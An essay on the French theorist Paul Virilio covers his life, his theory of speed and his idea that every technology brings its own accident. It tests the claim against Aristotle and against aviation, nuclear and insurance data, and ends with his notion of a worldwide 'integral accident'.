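# The integral accident: Paul Virilio's claim that every technology invents its own catastrophe

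## Who was Paul Virilio, and why did he write about speed?

Paul Virilio (1932–2018) was a French writer on technology, war and cities who taught architecture in Paris for thirty years. His best-known line is that the invention of the ship was also the invention of the shipwreck. He meant that a new technology makes a new kind of failure possible, and he counted that failure as part of the technology. He also claimed that once networks connect the whole world instantly, an accident could happen everywhere at once rather than in one place. He called this the "integral accident". Both claims rest on a theory of speed, which he traced to what he saw as a boy during the Second World War.

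### The war and the bunkers

Virilio's fullest account of his own life is his November 1997 interview with the British academic John Armitage, *From Modernism to Hypermodernism and Beyond* (1999). His mother was Breton. His father was Italian and a communist, a dangerous combination in occupied France. Virilio left Paris for the port of Nantes in the evacuation of 1939, as Armitage relates in *Beyond Postmodernism* (2000), and the German army arrived there the next year, ahead of the news of its advance. Virilio told the American scholar James Der Derian, also in 1997, that ten minutes after the radio announced the Germans were in Orléans, more than 250 kilometers away, he heard them in the street.

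Then the Allies bombed the city. Virilio said that to a child a city is as permanent as the Alps, but a single raid had razed this one. He described the raids again in a 2010 interview with the journalist Caroline Dumoucel, reprinted in *Paul Virilio, Thinker of the "Science of Speed" and the Acceleration* (2018). His father refused to use the cellars because people had drowned in them when the water pipes burst, so the family lay down in the fields, where the bombs covered them in dust. He was living next door to his enemies while his friends were trying to kill him. Mark Lacy writes in *Paul Virilio (1932 – 2018)* that the war left him feeling that the world was as impermanent as a film set.

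Virilio was in his sixties when he told Der Derian, "War was my university." Many other French children lived through the same raids and drew different lessons. The story explains his habit of seeing the potential accident in a machine, but it isn't evidence that the habit was sound.

During the occupation Virilio lived an hour from the sea but never saw it, because the Germans had closed the coast. When he reached the beach after the liberation, he found it littered with concrete bunkers from the Atlantic Wall, a line of some 15,000 fortifications that Germany had built along the western European coast as far as Denmark to stop an Allied landing. To him they looked like the statues on Easter Island. He photographed them from 1957 to 1965 and made them the subject of his first major book, *Bunker Archeology* (1975). The scale of the planning struck him. In a later interview with Armitage,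 *The Kosovo War Took Place In Orbital Space* (2000), he said he had come to see a whole continent reorganized like a single walled city, and that from then on he cared about logistics, transport and supply. The wall was also a fixed defense that had lost to a mobile enemy, and much of his later theory expands on that.

### Faith, perception and architecture

Christianity was another influence on Virilio. He converted at 18, soon after the war, and chose to do so with a worker-priest, one of the French clergy who took factory jobs and lived among the workers. He told Armitage that he had no gift for writing about his faith, and his books do not argue from it, but it influenced them. He observed that new technologies offer ubiquity, instantaneity and immediacy, which theologians used to reserve for God, and he thought that a society without some religious culture would not understand what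 it was building.

After military service in Algeria, Virilio attended the Sorbonne lectures of Maurice Merleau-Ponty, the leading French philosopher of phenomenology, which starts from how things appear to the person experiencing them. This shaped Virilio's questions about speed. He wanted to know what the driver of a car sees, rather than how fast the car goes. He told Dumoucel that he had once driven his Jaguar at more than 200 kilometers an hour and noticed that the faster he went, the farther ahead he had to look and the less he saw to either side, where danger usually comes from.

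Virilio trained as a maker of stained glass and never qualified as an architect, but he and the architect Claude Parent designed a church at Nevers in the 1960s, modeled on a bunker. In 1968 the students of the École Spéciale d'Architecture in Paris asked for him as a teacher. He became the school's director of studies in 1973 and its general director in 1975, according to the European Graduate School's *Paul Virilio*, and he retired from teaching in 1998. He meant to use the time to write a book on the integral accident, which he had told Armitage would be his book for the year 2000. In 2010 Dumoucel pointed out to him that he still had not written it. Instead, he produced an exhibition on accidents in 2002, several shorter books and many interviews.

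### Dromology

Virilio called his subject dromology, from the Greek *dromos*, a race or racecourse. It is the study of speed and its effects on war, politics and society, and he set it out in *Speed and Politics* (1977). He complained that historians write about wealth and neglect speed. He liked to say that if time is money, then speed is power. Being able to move or send messages faster than other people, whether by cavalry, navy, railway or telegraph, makes it possible to control them. In practice, land belongs to whoever can cross and patrol it, regardless of deeds and treaties. He saw people within a society as ranked by speed too, in an order that matches their ranking by wealth.

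Virilio thought that war drives history, which he wrote progresses at the speed of its weapons systems. His main example is the walled town of the Middle Ages. The wall slowed everybody down, holding off armies and regulating the movements of the townspeople. Weapons that were easier to move and faster to use later left the walls exposed and turned siege warfare into a war of movement, and the political order that had depended on the walls ended. Armitage contrasts Virilio's military conception of history with the materialist one of Marx, who explained the passage from feudalism to capitalism by economics. Virilio wanted to add a political economy of speed to the political economy of wealth, not replace it, which is a more modest position than his slogans suggest.

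GPS supports Virilio's argument better than the internet does. The satellite positioning system guided bombs onto targets in Kosovo and was already turning up in ordinary cars. Virilio told the journalist David Dufresne, in one of the 16 Beaver Group's *2 More Virilio Interviews* (2004), that the internet descended from Arpanet, a Pentagon network intended to resist the effects of a nuclear war. The Pentagon did pay for Arpanet, but the people who ran the project said they had wanted to share scarce computers. Both technologies had military funding, but a military need for speed is much plainer in the case of GPS.

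### Three revolutions of speed

Virilio divided the modern history of speed into three revolutions, and the scheme hardly changes from one text to the next. In *The velocity of war and why faster isn't always smarter*, Andy Owen finds the same three in *Crepuscular Dawn*, a 2002 book of conversations.

Engines brought the revolution in transport. The standard example is the railway, which carried goods and troops faster than horses could. Jets later outpaced trains. Virilio called these gains relative because each vehicle is faster only in comparison with the one before it.

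The revolution in transmission began with Marconi and radio, which sends a signal at the speed of light without a vehicle. Nothing can travel faster, so Virilio called this speed absolute. He thought of the revolutions in transport and transmission as nearly simultaneous, since the railway and the telegraph developed together.

Virilio thought the revolution in transplantation was just starting in the 1990s. Machines had become small enough to go inside the body. He gave the example of the cardiac pacemaker, which sets the rhythm of a patient's life, and mentioned prematurely born twin sisters who had worn one almost from birth. Armitage objected that it would be hard to make this complaint to someone kept alive by a pacemaker. Virilio answered that such devices start as help for people who need them and end up forced on people who don't, but he gave no example of this happening.

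Virilio's argument about accidents depends on transport and transmission and does not need the example of the pacemaker. Ships, trains and planes travel at relative speeds and crash in one place. Signals travel at absolute speed, which he believed meant an accident was no longer confined to one place.

### Real time

Virilio uses "real time" to describe the condition that transmission creates, in which communication is so fast that distant people and machines can act on an event while it is still happening. Light takes about a fifteenth of a second to travel halfway around the Earth, a delay no human being would notice. Virilio insisted that the important change was the ability to act at a distance, not just to receive information from a distance. A trader connected to the exchange changes prices by reacting to them, which someone reading yesterday's prices in a newspaper cannot do.

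Virilio told Armitage that from the late 1970s, real time had begun to replace real space in importance in politics and strategy. His favorite illustration was the Gulf War of 1991. In his view, it was a small regional war in space but a world war in time, because satellites monitored the battlefield and television showed it live on every continent. Local time, in which a town or country has its own history, was giving way to a single worldwide time.

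Virilio worried about speed mostly because of its effect on judgment. Thinking and consulting others take time. When people have to answer at once, they fall back on reflex, and he did not believe that a democracy could function by reflex. He had already written in *Speed and Politics* that freedom decreases as speed increases. In Real Life's *Inventing the Shipwreck*, the historian of technology Zachary Loeb explains Virilio's idea that when people must act in real time, they have almost no time left to choose what to do.

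Virilio liked to explain this in terms of Einstein, though he admitted to Armitage that he meant "not the physicists' relativity, but our relativity", the shrinking of distance as people live it. His argument works just as well without the physics. A more serious problem is that he often writes as if everything attached to a fast signal moved as fast as the signal. A share price crosses the Atlantic in a fraction of a second, but a shipload of spare parts still takes a week or more. Much of what people do in response to the share price also takes that long.

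### How he wrote, and what that means for a reader

Virilio published well over two dozen books, most of them thin. Several are not books he wrote in the usual sense. *Pure War*, which made his name in English, consists of conversations with Sylvère Lotringer, the founder of the publishing house Semiotext(e). The media theorist McKenzie Wark, in *How Philosopher Paul Virilio (1932–2018) Spoke to an Age of Acceleration*, describes it as a book Virilio "did not exactly write". Loeb thinks Virilio is easiest to follow in the dialogues, which is probably right, because an interviewer can stop him and ask what he means.

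Virilio tended to write in aphorisms. "I always write with images," he told Louise Wilson in *Cyberwar, God And Television* (1994). He regarded philosophy as a branch of literature and thought Shakespeare perhaps ranked above Kant. He also coined words constantly. In Radical Philosophy's *Paul Virilio, 1932–2018*, the semiotician Paolo Fabbri lists many of them, including claustropolis, dromosphere and trajectography, and defends them as experimental writing.

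Virilio rarely supports his claims with measurements. To show that automated systems can set off a worldwide crisis, he told Armitage that automated trading programs had sparked the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, but he gave no figures or source. Economists usually start their explanations with currencies pegged to the dollar and heavy short-term borrowing from abroad. Trading programs may have helped the panic spread quickly, but Virilio claimed that they started it.

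Virilio also varied his key term. In one answer to Armitage in 1997, he also called the integral accident "generalized" and "general"; with Der Derian he called it "global", and in *Crepuscular Dawn* "universal" and "total". The meaning changes with the adjective. Sometimes the term means an accident that affects the whole world at once, and sometimes one that sets off further accidents. No single text settles the meaning, and the book that might have done so does not exist. Readers therefore have to compare several texts to work out his position, giving more weight to what he repeated than to what he said once. He often repeated himself. Dumoucel, introducing her interview *Paul Virilio* (2010), remarked that he had been saying essentially the same thing for thirty years, and when she asked him about the shipwreck, he agreed that he had been repeating it forever.

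These texts matter most for Virilio's idea of the accident. Most of the dates come from the European Graduate School. Those for the 1986 essay come from the reference list in Armitage, and the French date of the last book comes from Monoskop's *Paul Virilio*.

| Text | French original | English version | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pure War* | none before the English | 1983, revised 1997 | conversations with Lotringer |
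| "The Museum of Accidents" | 1986 | 1989 | essay, named after a museum he wanted built |
| *Open Sky* | *La vitesse de libération*, 1995 | 1997 | book |
| *Politics of the Very Worst* | *Cybermonde, la politique du pire*, 1996 | 1999 | interview with Philippe Petit |
| *The Information Bomb* | *La bombe informatique*, 1998 | 2000 | book |
| *Unknown Quantity* | *Ce qui arrive* ("what happens"), 2002 | 2003 | book of the exhibition |
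| *The Original Accident* | *L'accident originel*, 2005 | 2007 | book |
| *The Great Accelerator* | *Le grand accélérateur*, 2010 | 2012 | book |

Citing *Pure War* requires some care because its editions differ. Loeb's essay in Real Life dates the book to 1983 and quotes a passage in which Virilio laughs at the idea that the internet will bring world democracy. Hardly anybody outside a few laboratories had heard of the internet in 1983, so the passage must come from a later edition. The 1997 revision already had a new postscript on information war.

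## Does every invention bring its own accident?

Virilio used his line about the ship and the shipwreck to make several different claims. Sometimes he meant only that nobody can be shipwrecked without a ship. At other times he meant that every machine adds a new way to fail, that the failure is certain to happen, that better machines have worse failures, or that people find out what a machine is when it breaks. The first claim is true by definition, but the others depend on evidence.

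### How the wording changed

The earliest version of the claim comes from *Pure War* (2008 edition), where Virilio tells Lotringer in conversation that every technology "produces, provokes, programs a specific accident". The passage mentions nothing later than 1983, so it probably goes back to the first edition. His main example is the railroad. People in the age of Jules Verne saw it as a machine for speed and progress, he says, but its inventors had also invented the railway catastrophe. He treats the boat, the steam engine and the airplane the same way, and says that highways brought with them the pileup, in which 300 cars can crash within five minutes. His three verbs differ in strength, since provoking a derailment only makes it more likely, while programming one makes it certain.

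Three years later, in *The Museum of Accidents*, Virilio added electrocution and the hazards of the chemical and nuclear industries. He wrote the essay for the opening of a science museum at La Villette in Paris, soon after the space shuttle Challenger exploded. He now attributed "specialized accidents" to each period of technology rather than to each machine. Anyone who acquires a tool, he argued, also acquires a danger, slight or major. He described the accident as "unusual and yet inevitable". An accident can be both, because a small chance of failure on each use adds up over many uses.

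The most quoted version of the claim comes from Virilio's 1996 interview with Philippe Petit. As the sociologist Mark Featherstone reproduces it in *Speed and Violence*, Virilio called the accident "an inverted miracle" and said that technology carries a negativity which arrives at the same time as progress. In *Open Sky*, as Loeb notes in Real Life, Virilio drew a practical moral from the shipwreck, that people should examine the hidden face of a new technology before it shows itself. By 2002 he put the claim more starkly, as "No gain without a corresponding loss", which PopMatters quotes in *Unknown Quantity by Paul Virilio*, a review of his exhibition book. In a passage Loeb quotes from *The Original Accident* (2005), Virilio asked for a quick definition of the disasters peculiar to new technologies and for attention to how frequently they recur. He was right to ask about frequency, which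 the earlier versions had left out.

In 2010 Virilio was still widening the claim. He told Dumoucel that whoever invents the plane invents the breakdown as well as the crash, because a jet engine is sensitive to birds and volcanic ash. That spring, ash from an Icelandic volcano had grounded flights across much of Europe, though no plane had crashed.

The general idea was older than Virilio, as he acknowledged. A second essay called *The Museum of Accidents* (2006), written for the 2002 exhibition and later reprinted in a journal, quotes the French writer Gaston Rageot, who remarked in 1928 that speed had brought new types of accident and left the motorist's fate to pure chance. The exhibition took its motto from Hannah Arendt, who called progress and catastrophe two sides of one coin. Virilio's contribution was to state the idea as a correction of Aristotle.

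### What Aristotle meant by an accident

For Aristotle, the substance of a thing is what it is in itself, and an accident is something that merely happens to be true of it. A man is an animal by nature, but his being pale is an accident, since men are neither always nor usually pale. In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle gives two examples closer to the word's modern meaning. Someone digging a hole for a plant finds treasure. A traveler bound for another port ends up on the island of Aegina because of a storm or pirates, not because of anything about himself.

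Aristotle concludes later in the same work that there can be no science of the accidental. Science deals with what happens always or for the most part, because otherwise nobody could teach it or learn it. A doctor can teach that honey-water helps a patient with a fever, since it usually does. Wintry cold in the hottest weeks of summer follows no such rule. A confectioner who aims only to please may happen to make something wholesome, but there is no craft of making wholesome food by accident.

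Virilio wanted to reverse Aristotle's distinction. He told Lotringer that the accident was becoming necessary and the substance contingent, which would make the ship incidental to the shipwreck. By 1986 he was asking for something milder, an awareness of the "symmetry" between the two. The full reversal fits only the weapons of war, and his 1986 essay does say that the logic of war requires disasters as a principle. But because a shell exists to explode, its explosion isn't an accident in Aristotle's sense, though a failure to explode would be. Symmetry is the better description for ships and trains, and Virilio had come close to it in 1983, when he said that the substance should include both the object and its accident.

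In the same essay, Virilio calls for a refutation of Aristotle's dictum that there is no science of accidents. His evidence was the simulator, which lets engineers rehearse a failure before it happens, but insurance would have been a better example. An insurer that covers a million houses can estimate closely how many will burn down next year, though not which ones. Such estimates are right for the most part, which is all that Aristotle asked of a science. So there is a science of accidents in large numbers, although Aristotle is still right about any single fire. Virilio needed this science to support his claim about technology, but he hardly ever used it.

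### A word with two meanings

Aristotle's term covers both a property, such as a musician's paleness, and an event, such as finding treasure. The modern word usually adds that something bad happened. The philosopher Yuk Hui, whose article *Algorithmic Catastrophe* extends the idea to software, says that Virilio saw the two meanings come together in technological disasters. Arguably, Virilio also slid from one to the other. He told Petit that if no substance can exist without an accident, then nobody can develop a technical object without generating its specific accident. The premise is true of properties, since any ship has some features that it could have lacked, such as its color. But the conclusion is about an event and doesn't follow from the premise, so the argument fails as a deduction.

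Aristotle mentions a second kind of accident in the same chapter, and it supports a better argument. This kind belongs to a thing because of what it is, without being part of its definition. For example, the angles of every triangle add up to two right angles, which follows from being a triangle but isn't what "triangle" means. The ability to sink belongs to ships in much the same way. A definition of a ship need not mention sinking, but anything that floats by keeping water out will sink if enough water gets in. Every ship must therefore be able to sink, though any particular ship may never do so. Virilio is right that the capacity for disaster comes with the object, but wrong to treat the disaster itself as equally necessary. Whether and how often it happens depends on the weather, the crew, the maintenance and the number of voyages.

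Virilio also knew that accidents can be happy. He gave Dumoucel the examples of love at first sight and winning the lottery, which are similar to Aristotle's example of finding treasure. The philosophy allows an invention to bring lucky accidents as well as disasters. Virilio left the lucky ones out of his line about the ship, so its gloom comes from his choice of examples, not from Aristotle. He was also not a careful reader of ancient philosophy. He liked to credit Aristotle with saying that time is the accident of accidents, but ancient writers attribute this view to Epicurus.

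### Without ships there are no shipwrecks

The weakest version of the claim, that there can be no shipwreck without a ship, is true by definition, and nobody disputes it. Virilio thought its obviousness was a point in his favor. He told Dumoucel that having to keep repeating something so plain showed how far the propaganda of progress had gone. He may have been right that engineers and advertisers prefer not to mention the wreck. But a statement that is true by definition is no help in deciding whether to build a ship. Without ships there would be no rescues at sea either, and without houses there would be no house fires. People who had no ships were not safe from famine or floods. To learn whether the ship did more harm than good, one has to compare what happens with it to what happened without it.

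### Each technology adds a new kind of failure

Virilio's claim that every invention brings its own accident is substantive and holds up well. Trains could not derail before there were railways. The claim holds even for devices whose only purpose is safety. After the loss of the Titanic, new rules led shipowners to carry more lifeboats. The owners of the Eastland, an already top-heavy excursion steamer on the Great Lakes, added theirs high on the ship, and in July 1915 it rolled over at its dock in Chicago and killed 844 people. In the 1990s, front air bags killed small children in minor collisions they would otherwise have survived. Engineers then changed the air bags, which have saved many thousands of lives.

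How informative Virilio's claim is depends on how finely one sorts accidents into kinds. Electrocution by the power grid is new only if it is counted separately from death by lightning, which kills in nearly the same way, and shipwreck is new only if it is counted separately from drowning. If the kinds are narrow enough, even the paper clip has its own accident, and the claim is true but uninteresting. The claim matters when existing habits and rules do not cover the new accident. For example, people who had spent their lives around horses misjudged how fast early trains were approaching.

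The 2002 slogan goes further. A "corresponding" loss suggests that the new harm balances the new benefit, and nothing in Virilio's texts supports that. Technologies also remove kinds of failure; few people now die under the wheels of a runaway coach. And turning down a technology means accepting the accidents of whatever replaces it. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that in the year after the attacks of September 11, 2001, about 1,600 more Americans than usual died on the roads because people were driving instead of flying. They avoided planes out of fear, although a fatal accident was more likely on the road.

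### With enough use, the accident will happen

When Virilio called the accident "unusual and yet inevitable", he probably meant what *The Accidents Waiting To Happen*, ArtsJournal's digest of a press report on his plan for a museum, says: the accident is bound to occur, and only its timing and consequences are now hard to predict. He told Le Monde that such accidents are not contingent (Courtois and Guerrin, 2008, *Paul Virilio on the crisis*).

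If the risk of a crash is one in 10 million per flight and airlines make 35 million flights a year, the expected number of crashes is 3.5 a year. Each flight has a 0.9999999 chance of landing safely, so the chance that all 35 million do is 0.9999999 multiplied by itself 35 million times, or about 3%. The chance of at least one crash in the year is therefore about 97%.

If flying were ten times safer, with one crash in 100 million flights, the expected number of crashes would drop to 0.35 a year and the chance of at least one to about 30%. Over ten years, however, airlines would make 350 million flights. The expected number of crashes would then be 3.5 and the chance of at least one 97%, the same as in a single year at the original crash rate.

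| Crash risk per flight | Period | Flights | Expected crashes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | one year | 35 million | 3.5 | 97% |
| 1 in 100 million | one year | 35 million | 0.35 | 30% |
| 1 in 100 million | ten years | 350 million | 3.5 | 97% |

The calculation treats flights as independent, but they are not entirely so. Two planes with the same design fault may crash for the same reason, as two Boeing 737 MAX jets did in October 2018 and March 2019. If crashes cluster, the average stays the same but years without a crash become a little more common.

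So an accident can be unusual for any one passenger and still be inevitable for the industry. At the higher of the two risks, someone who took one flight a day could expect to fly for about 27,000 years before a crash. Virilio tends to write about the industry as a whole but leaves his readers fearing a crash as passengers would.

Virilio's claim leaves out how often people use a technology and how its risk changes over time. A crash becomes nearly certain only when the number of flights multiplied by the risk per flight is large, and some technologies never reach that point. NASA retired the Saturn V, the rocket that carried astronauts to the Moon, after 13 flights without losing a crew. Risk can also fall while a machine is still in use. Suppose a small fleet can expect 0.35 crashes in its first decade, and its operators then halve that figure every ten years. Even if the planes fly forever,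 the expected total is only 0.7, and there is about an even chance that none of them ever crashes. Breakdown is inevitable only for things that people use very often, at a risk that doesn't fall fast enough. Fabbri's obituary of Virilio in Radical Philosophy therefore overstates the case when it calls breakdown the inevitable outcome of any technical making.

No single accident is inevitable in this sense either. Investigators can usually name something that would have prevented a given crash, such as a working sensor or a different instruction to the crew. But nobody can prevent every crash, since that would mean getting every flight right.

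### The more powerful the technology, the worse the accident

Virilio once wrote that by designing a plane for 800 passengers, Airbus had created 800 potential victims. Courtois and Guerrin quoted the remark back to him in 2008, a year after the plane, the A380, entered service. Virilio was describing the worst case. A fuller plane raises the number of people who can die in one crash, but it doesn't necessarily raise the risk to each passenger. If 800 people travel on one flight instead of four flights of 200, and every flight has the same small chance of crashing, crashes are a quarter as frequent but kill four times as many people, so the expected number of deaths is the same.

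No one died in an A380 crash during the plane's first eighteen years of passenger service. In November 2010, an engine on a Qantas A380 blew apart soon after takeoff from Singapore, and fragments tore through the wing. The crew landed with all 469 people aboard unharmed. The deadliest accident in aviation is still the 1977 collision of two Boeing 747s on a runway at Tenerife, which killed 583 people, even though airlines have since flown more and larger planes.

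The long record of air travel goes against Virilio more strongly. In "Airline safety: Still getting better?", Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) calculated the chance that a passenger who boards a scheduled flight will die on it. The risk was 1 in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977, fell by about half or more in each decade after that, and reached 1 in 13.7 million in 2018 to 2022, about a fortieth of the earlier figure. Estimated total deaths fell too, even though planes became bigger and far more numerous, and passenger numbers rose from about 310 million in 1970 to about 4.5 billion in 2019. At the risks Barnett and Reig Torra found, those passenger numbers imply almost 900 deaths a year in the early period and about 330 in the later one.

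Fatal accidents are so rare that a single crash can make one year look like a reversal of this trend. IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted seven fatal accidents and 244 deaths on board in 2024, in about 40 million flights. In June 2025, one Air India crash killed 241 of the 242 people on the plane, nearly as many as had died in all of 2024.

Ships, which gave Virilio his example, have become safer too. The insurer Allianz counted 27 large vessels lost in 2024, compared with more than 200 a year in the 1990s. Crowding and a lack of supervision can also do more harm than more powerful technology. In the deadliest peacetime shipwreck, more than 4,000 people died when the Doña Paz, an overcrowded ferry that was not especially advanced, collided with an oil tanker in the Philippines in 1987.

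Nuclear energy is the best case for Virilio. "Of Disasters and Dragon Kings" (2017), by Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette, estimates the cost of each of 175 nuclear incidents and accidents. The rate of events costing more than $20 million fell from the 1970s on, with a sharp drop after Chernobyl, to about three per thousand reactors a year. The typical event also cost less after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. In both respects the industry looks like aviation. But the worst events did not become less costly. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined.

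Wheatley and colleagues describe the large costs with a Pareto distribution, a formula for quantities in which a few cases are far larger than the rest. They put its exponent, which sets how quickly accidents become rarer as they get bigger, between 0.5 and 0.6. With an exponent of 0.55, accidents that exceed ten times a given cost are 28% as frequent as accidents that exceed the cost itself. Each tenfold step up in size therefore brings just over a quarter as many accidents, each ten times as expensive, and adds nearly three times as much to the total. If the exponent were 2, a tenfold step would bring only 1% as many accidents and add a tenth as much, so small accidents would make up most of the total. With an exponent below 1, the average over a quiet period is almost worthless as a guide to the total harm. Even thirty years may be too short, since most of the harm comes from an event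 that hasn't happened yet.

This supports part of what Virilio said. A technology's accident rate can fall while most of its harm is still to come. But the figures measure harm in money, and they compare nuclear accidents only with one another. Per unit of electricity, coal has killed far more people than nuclear power, mostly through air pollution from plants that were running normally. Someone who judges a power station only by its accidents will miss that harm. Old and simple technology can also fail terribly. In 1975 the Banqiao dam in China, made largely of earth, collapsed in a typhoon, and the flood and its aftermath killed at least 26,000 people.

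More powerful technology raises the most harm an accident can do. Whether average harm also rises depends on how quickly accidents become rarer. In aviation, they became rarer fast enough to keep average harm from rising, but it is too early to say for nuclear power because two events make up most of the record.

### The Swiss Re figure

Virilio once offered a statistic for the general trend. In his essay for the 2002 exhibition, he cites a study from Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers and publishes a yearly count of disasters in its series *sigma*. He calls the study proof that industrial societies have developed major risk. According to Virilio, man-made damage had risen to 70% of the total, after a decade in which natural catastrophes had predominated.

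The number has several limitations. It covers only disasters that cost more than $35 million. It measures damage in money, so an insurer records a much smaller loss for a flood that ruins uninsured farmers than for a refinery fire. "Man-made" includes terrorism, which is not a failure of technology in the ordinary sense. The comparison is with the 1990s, so the new trend covered just a year or two at the time of writing.

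Virilio's footnote also probably has the wrong year. It cites Le Monde of February 24, 2001, but the essay cites a magazine article from January 2002 too, so he was still working on it after the attacks of September 11. Swiss Re's report on 2001, published in 2002, put insured property losses at about $34 billion. About $24 billion of that, or 70%, came from man-made disasters, mostly the September 11 attacks. His proof about industrial society therefore probably measures mainly the losses from one terrorist attack.

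Whatever the source, the trend did not last. In *Paul Virilio, l'accident comme ressource immatérielle* (2021), the architect Jean Richer cites Swiss Re's total of $146 billion in economic losses from natural and man-made disasters in 2019. Natural catastrophes made up more than nine-tenths of that total. For 2024, Swiss Re put insured losses from natural catastrophes alone at $137 billion, and man-made disasters made up less than a tenth of the combined figure.

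Virilio could reasonably reply that the two categories overlap. Richer blames much of the growing damage from coastal floods on decades of uncontrolled building on low ground, and notes that at Fukushima an earthquake and a tsunami exposed negligence in the plant's design and upkeep. A storm counts as natural even when people have built a city in its path and warmed the sea beneath it. But with this reply Virilio would have to give up the 70% statistic, which depends on separating natural damage from man-made damage.

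### The accident shows what the technology is

Virilio also claimed that accidents are a source of knowledge. He called the accident a revelation in his interview with Petit, and in *The Accident of Art* (Virilio and Lotringer, 2005), while discussing modern art, he says it reveals something "we would not otherwise know how to perceive". Richer applies the idea to buildings, arguing that an architect who treats a building as finished on the day it opens ignores the collapse or decay that will show what it was made of, and would do better to start from the end and work back.

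Engineers have good reason to agree. The de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner, and two of them broke up in the air within three months in 1954. Investigators put a whole Comet fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside it to simulate repeated flights, until the cabin split at the corner of an opening. Each flight had stretched the metal a little, and the stress near the openings was higher than the designers had calculated. Every Comet had this weakness, including those that landed safely, but people looked for it only after the two disasters. Their findings made later airliners safer.

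But a crash shows only one of the ways a plane can fail, and it may have as much to do with a tired crew or a manager's budget as with the plane. Safe landings are evidence too, and someone who studied only crashes would misunderstand what planes are for. Virilio's idea is more useful as advice about where to look, and it works best before anything has gone wrong, as when engineers test a part until it breaks.

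### Block signals, distress calls and fatalism

Claims like these made Virilio sound like a fatalist, and he complained about it. His best defense is a passage in the Petit interview, which Featherstone reproduces, that people quote much less often than the line about the ship. In it, Virilio says that technologies can develop only through the analysis and surpassing of their accidents, and he gives two examples of accidents that led to greater safety. He gets the history of both somewhat wrong.

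His first example is the railway block system. He says that engineers invented it at a meeting in Brussels in 1880, after accidents had multiplied. But the English telegraph pioneer William Fothergill Cooke had already proposed it in 1842, and some British lines were using it within a few years. On many early lines, staff kept trains apart by time, waiting some minutes after one left before sending the next. If the first train stopped out of sight, the second could run into it. The block system keeps trains apart by distance. It divides the line into sections and lets only one train into a section at a time. Signalmen use the telegraph to tell each other when a section is clear. Some railway companies resisted the expense. In June 1889, near Armagh in Ireland, part of a crowded Sunday-school excursion train rolled back down a hill into the train behind it, which had set off after the usual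 interval. About 80 people died, many of them children. Within three months Parliament had made the block system compulsory on passenger lines.

His second example is SOS, which he says came after the sinking of the Titanic. But an international conference had adopted the signal in 1906, and the Titanic's radio operators sent it on the night the ship sank in April 1912. The Carpathia heard the calls for help and picked up about 700 survivors. The Californian was closer, but its only radio operator had gone to bed. In response to the disaster, the first international convention on safety at sea, in 1914, required a continuous radio watch on many passenger ships and lifeboat places for everyone on board.

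In both cases the remedy existed before the disaster, and the accident created the political will to pay for it. This makes Virilio look less fatalistic, because people could have acted sooner, and some did. It also makes a technology's dangers seem less like hidden truths that only an accident can reveal, since Cooke had seen the danger of collisions in 1842, before Armagh.

Featherstone reads these examples more darkly. He argues that each local disaster renews the system by using up some of technology's excess, after which engineers make repairs and the whole system continues, faster than before. On this view, safety measures are part of the problem because they allow the acceleration to continue. This is a possible reading of Virilio, who did think that progress keeps pushing toward a limit, but it is very hard to test. If a crash and the improvements that follow it both confirm the theory,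 no accident record could count against it. It is better to accept the aviation figures as evidence against Virilio's suggestion that acceleration must multiply major accidents.

Virilio described his own position inconsistently, but mostly not as fatalism. He told Courtois and Guerrin that he did not believe the worst was unavoidable and that believing in chaos was a kind of intellectual arrogance. Earlier in the same interview, he had said that accidents are not contingent. Both statements can be true if he meant that accidents as a whole are inevitable but their severity is not. Loeb, in Real Life, finds a limited fatalism in him, the recognition that some planes will crash, without any belief that all of them must. That reading is fair to most of the texts. The flight arithmetic supports it too, but also shows that the number of crashes depends on what people do, which Virilio seldom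 mentioned.

The railway disaster and the sinking of the Titanic each killed people in one place and left the rest of the system working, so engineers and lawmakers could study what had happened and change the rules before the next disaster. Aviation became safe in the same way, over thousands of crashes. This only works when accidents are small enough for the system to survive and frequent enough to learn from. Virilio came to think that instant communication was producing a different kind of accident, which would reach everybody before anyone had learned from it.

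## What is the integral accident, and how would it come about?

Virilio contrasted the integral accident with transport accidents such as shipwrecks and derailments, which happen in one place while the rest of the world carries on. In an interview with Carlos Oliveira, *The Silence of the Lambs* (1996), he said that the speed of light had made possible an accident that "would occur simultaneously to the world as a whole". A year later, he told Armitage that the difference was the step from the relative speed of vehicles to the absolute speed of signals.

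This argument has a gap, because a signal that reaches everybody at once harms nobody unless something happens at the other end. Telegraph cables were already carrying messages across the Atlantic within minutes in 1866, so fast signals alone can't explain why the danger should appear in the 1990s. Virilio had partly filled the gap in "Speed and Information: Cyberspace Alarm!", his August 1995 article in Le Monde diplomatique. In an extract in Elon University's database of early predictions about the internet, he says the problem is computer communication, which he calls interactivity, rather than computer science. When someone in one city answers a signal from another, the answer becomes a new signal, so a disturbance can go around the world and come back stronger. Speed matters because it shortens each round, especially once machines do the answering.

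Virilio never settled how much of the world such an accident must affect. He told Petit in 1996 that it would affect the whole planet, or at least most of the people concerned by the technology, and that it had nothing to do with the Apocalypse. By that standard, a brief outage of a worldwide messaging service might qualify. *La bombe informatique* (Virilio, 1998), the French original of *The Information Bomb*, sets a much higher threshold, an accident that could stop the life of a continent or of several at once.

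### One name for several disasters

The French adjective *intégral* means complete, and the verb *intégrer* means to bring things together into a whole. Virilio used both senses. For him, the accident is complete because it happens everywhere, and it is also "the one that integrates all others", as he told Armitage. An accident can fit one sense without the other. A software fault could stop every payment terminal in the world at once without causing any other accidents. An earthquake could break a dam, the flood could wreck a chemical plant and the fumes could empty a town, all within one valley.

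In his 2002 catalogue essay, Virilio imagined a planetary chain reaction. The catastrophe would be both natural and man-made, belong to no particular technology or region, and draw in many other disasters. In the 1998 book he had compared the general accident to a fuel-air bomb, which spreads a cloud of fuel and then ignites it all.

Virilio also told Armitage that only an "integral ecological accident" could bring technical modernity to a halt, and that in a certain way he was forecasting one. By technical modernity he meant the outcome of two centuries of inventions, which together would produce the accident. This version doesn't depend on the speed of light, since most pollution builds up over years. Virilio gave two examples of accidents at absolute velocity, the collapse of a stock exchange and the radioactivity from a nuclear war. Only the stock exchange fits, because fallout moves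 with the wind. The cloud from Chernobyl took about two days to reach the Swedish power station where it set off the alarms.

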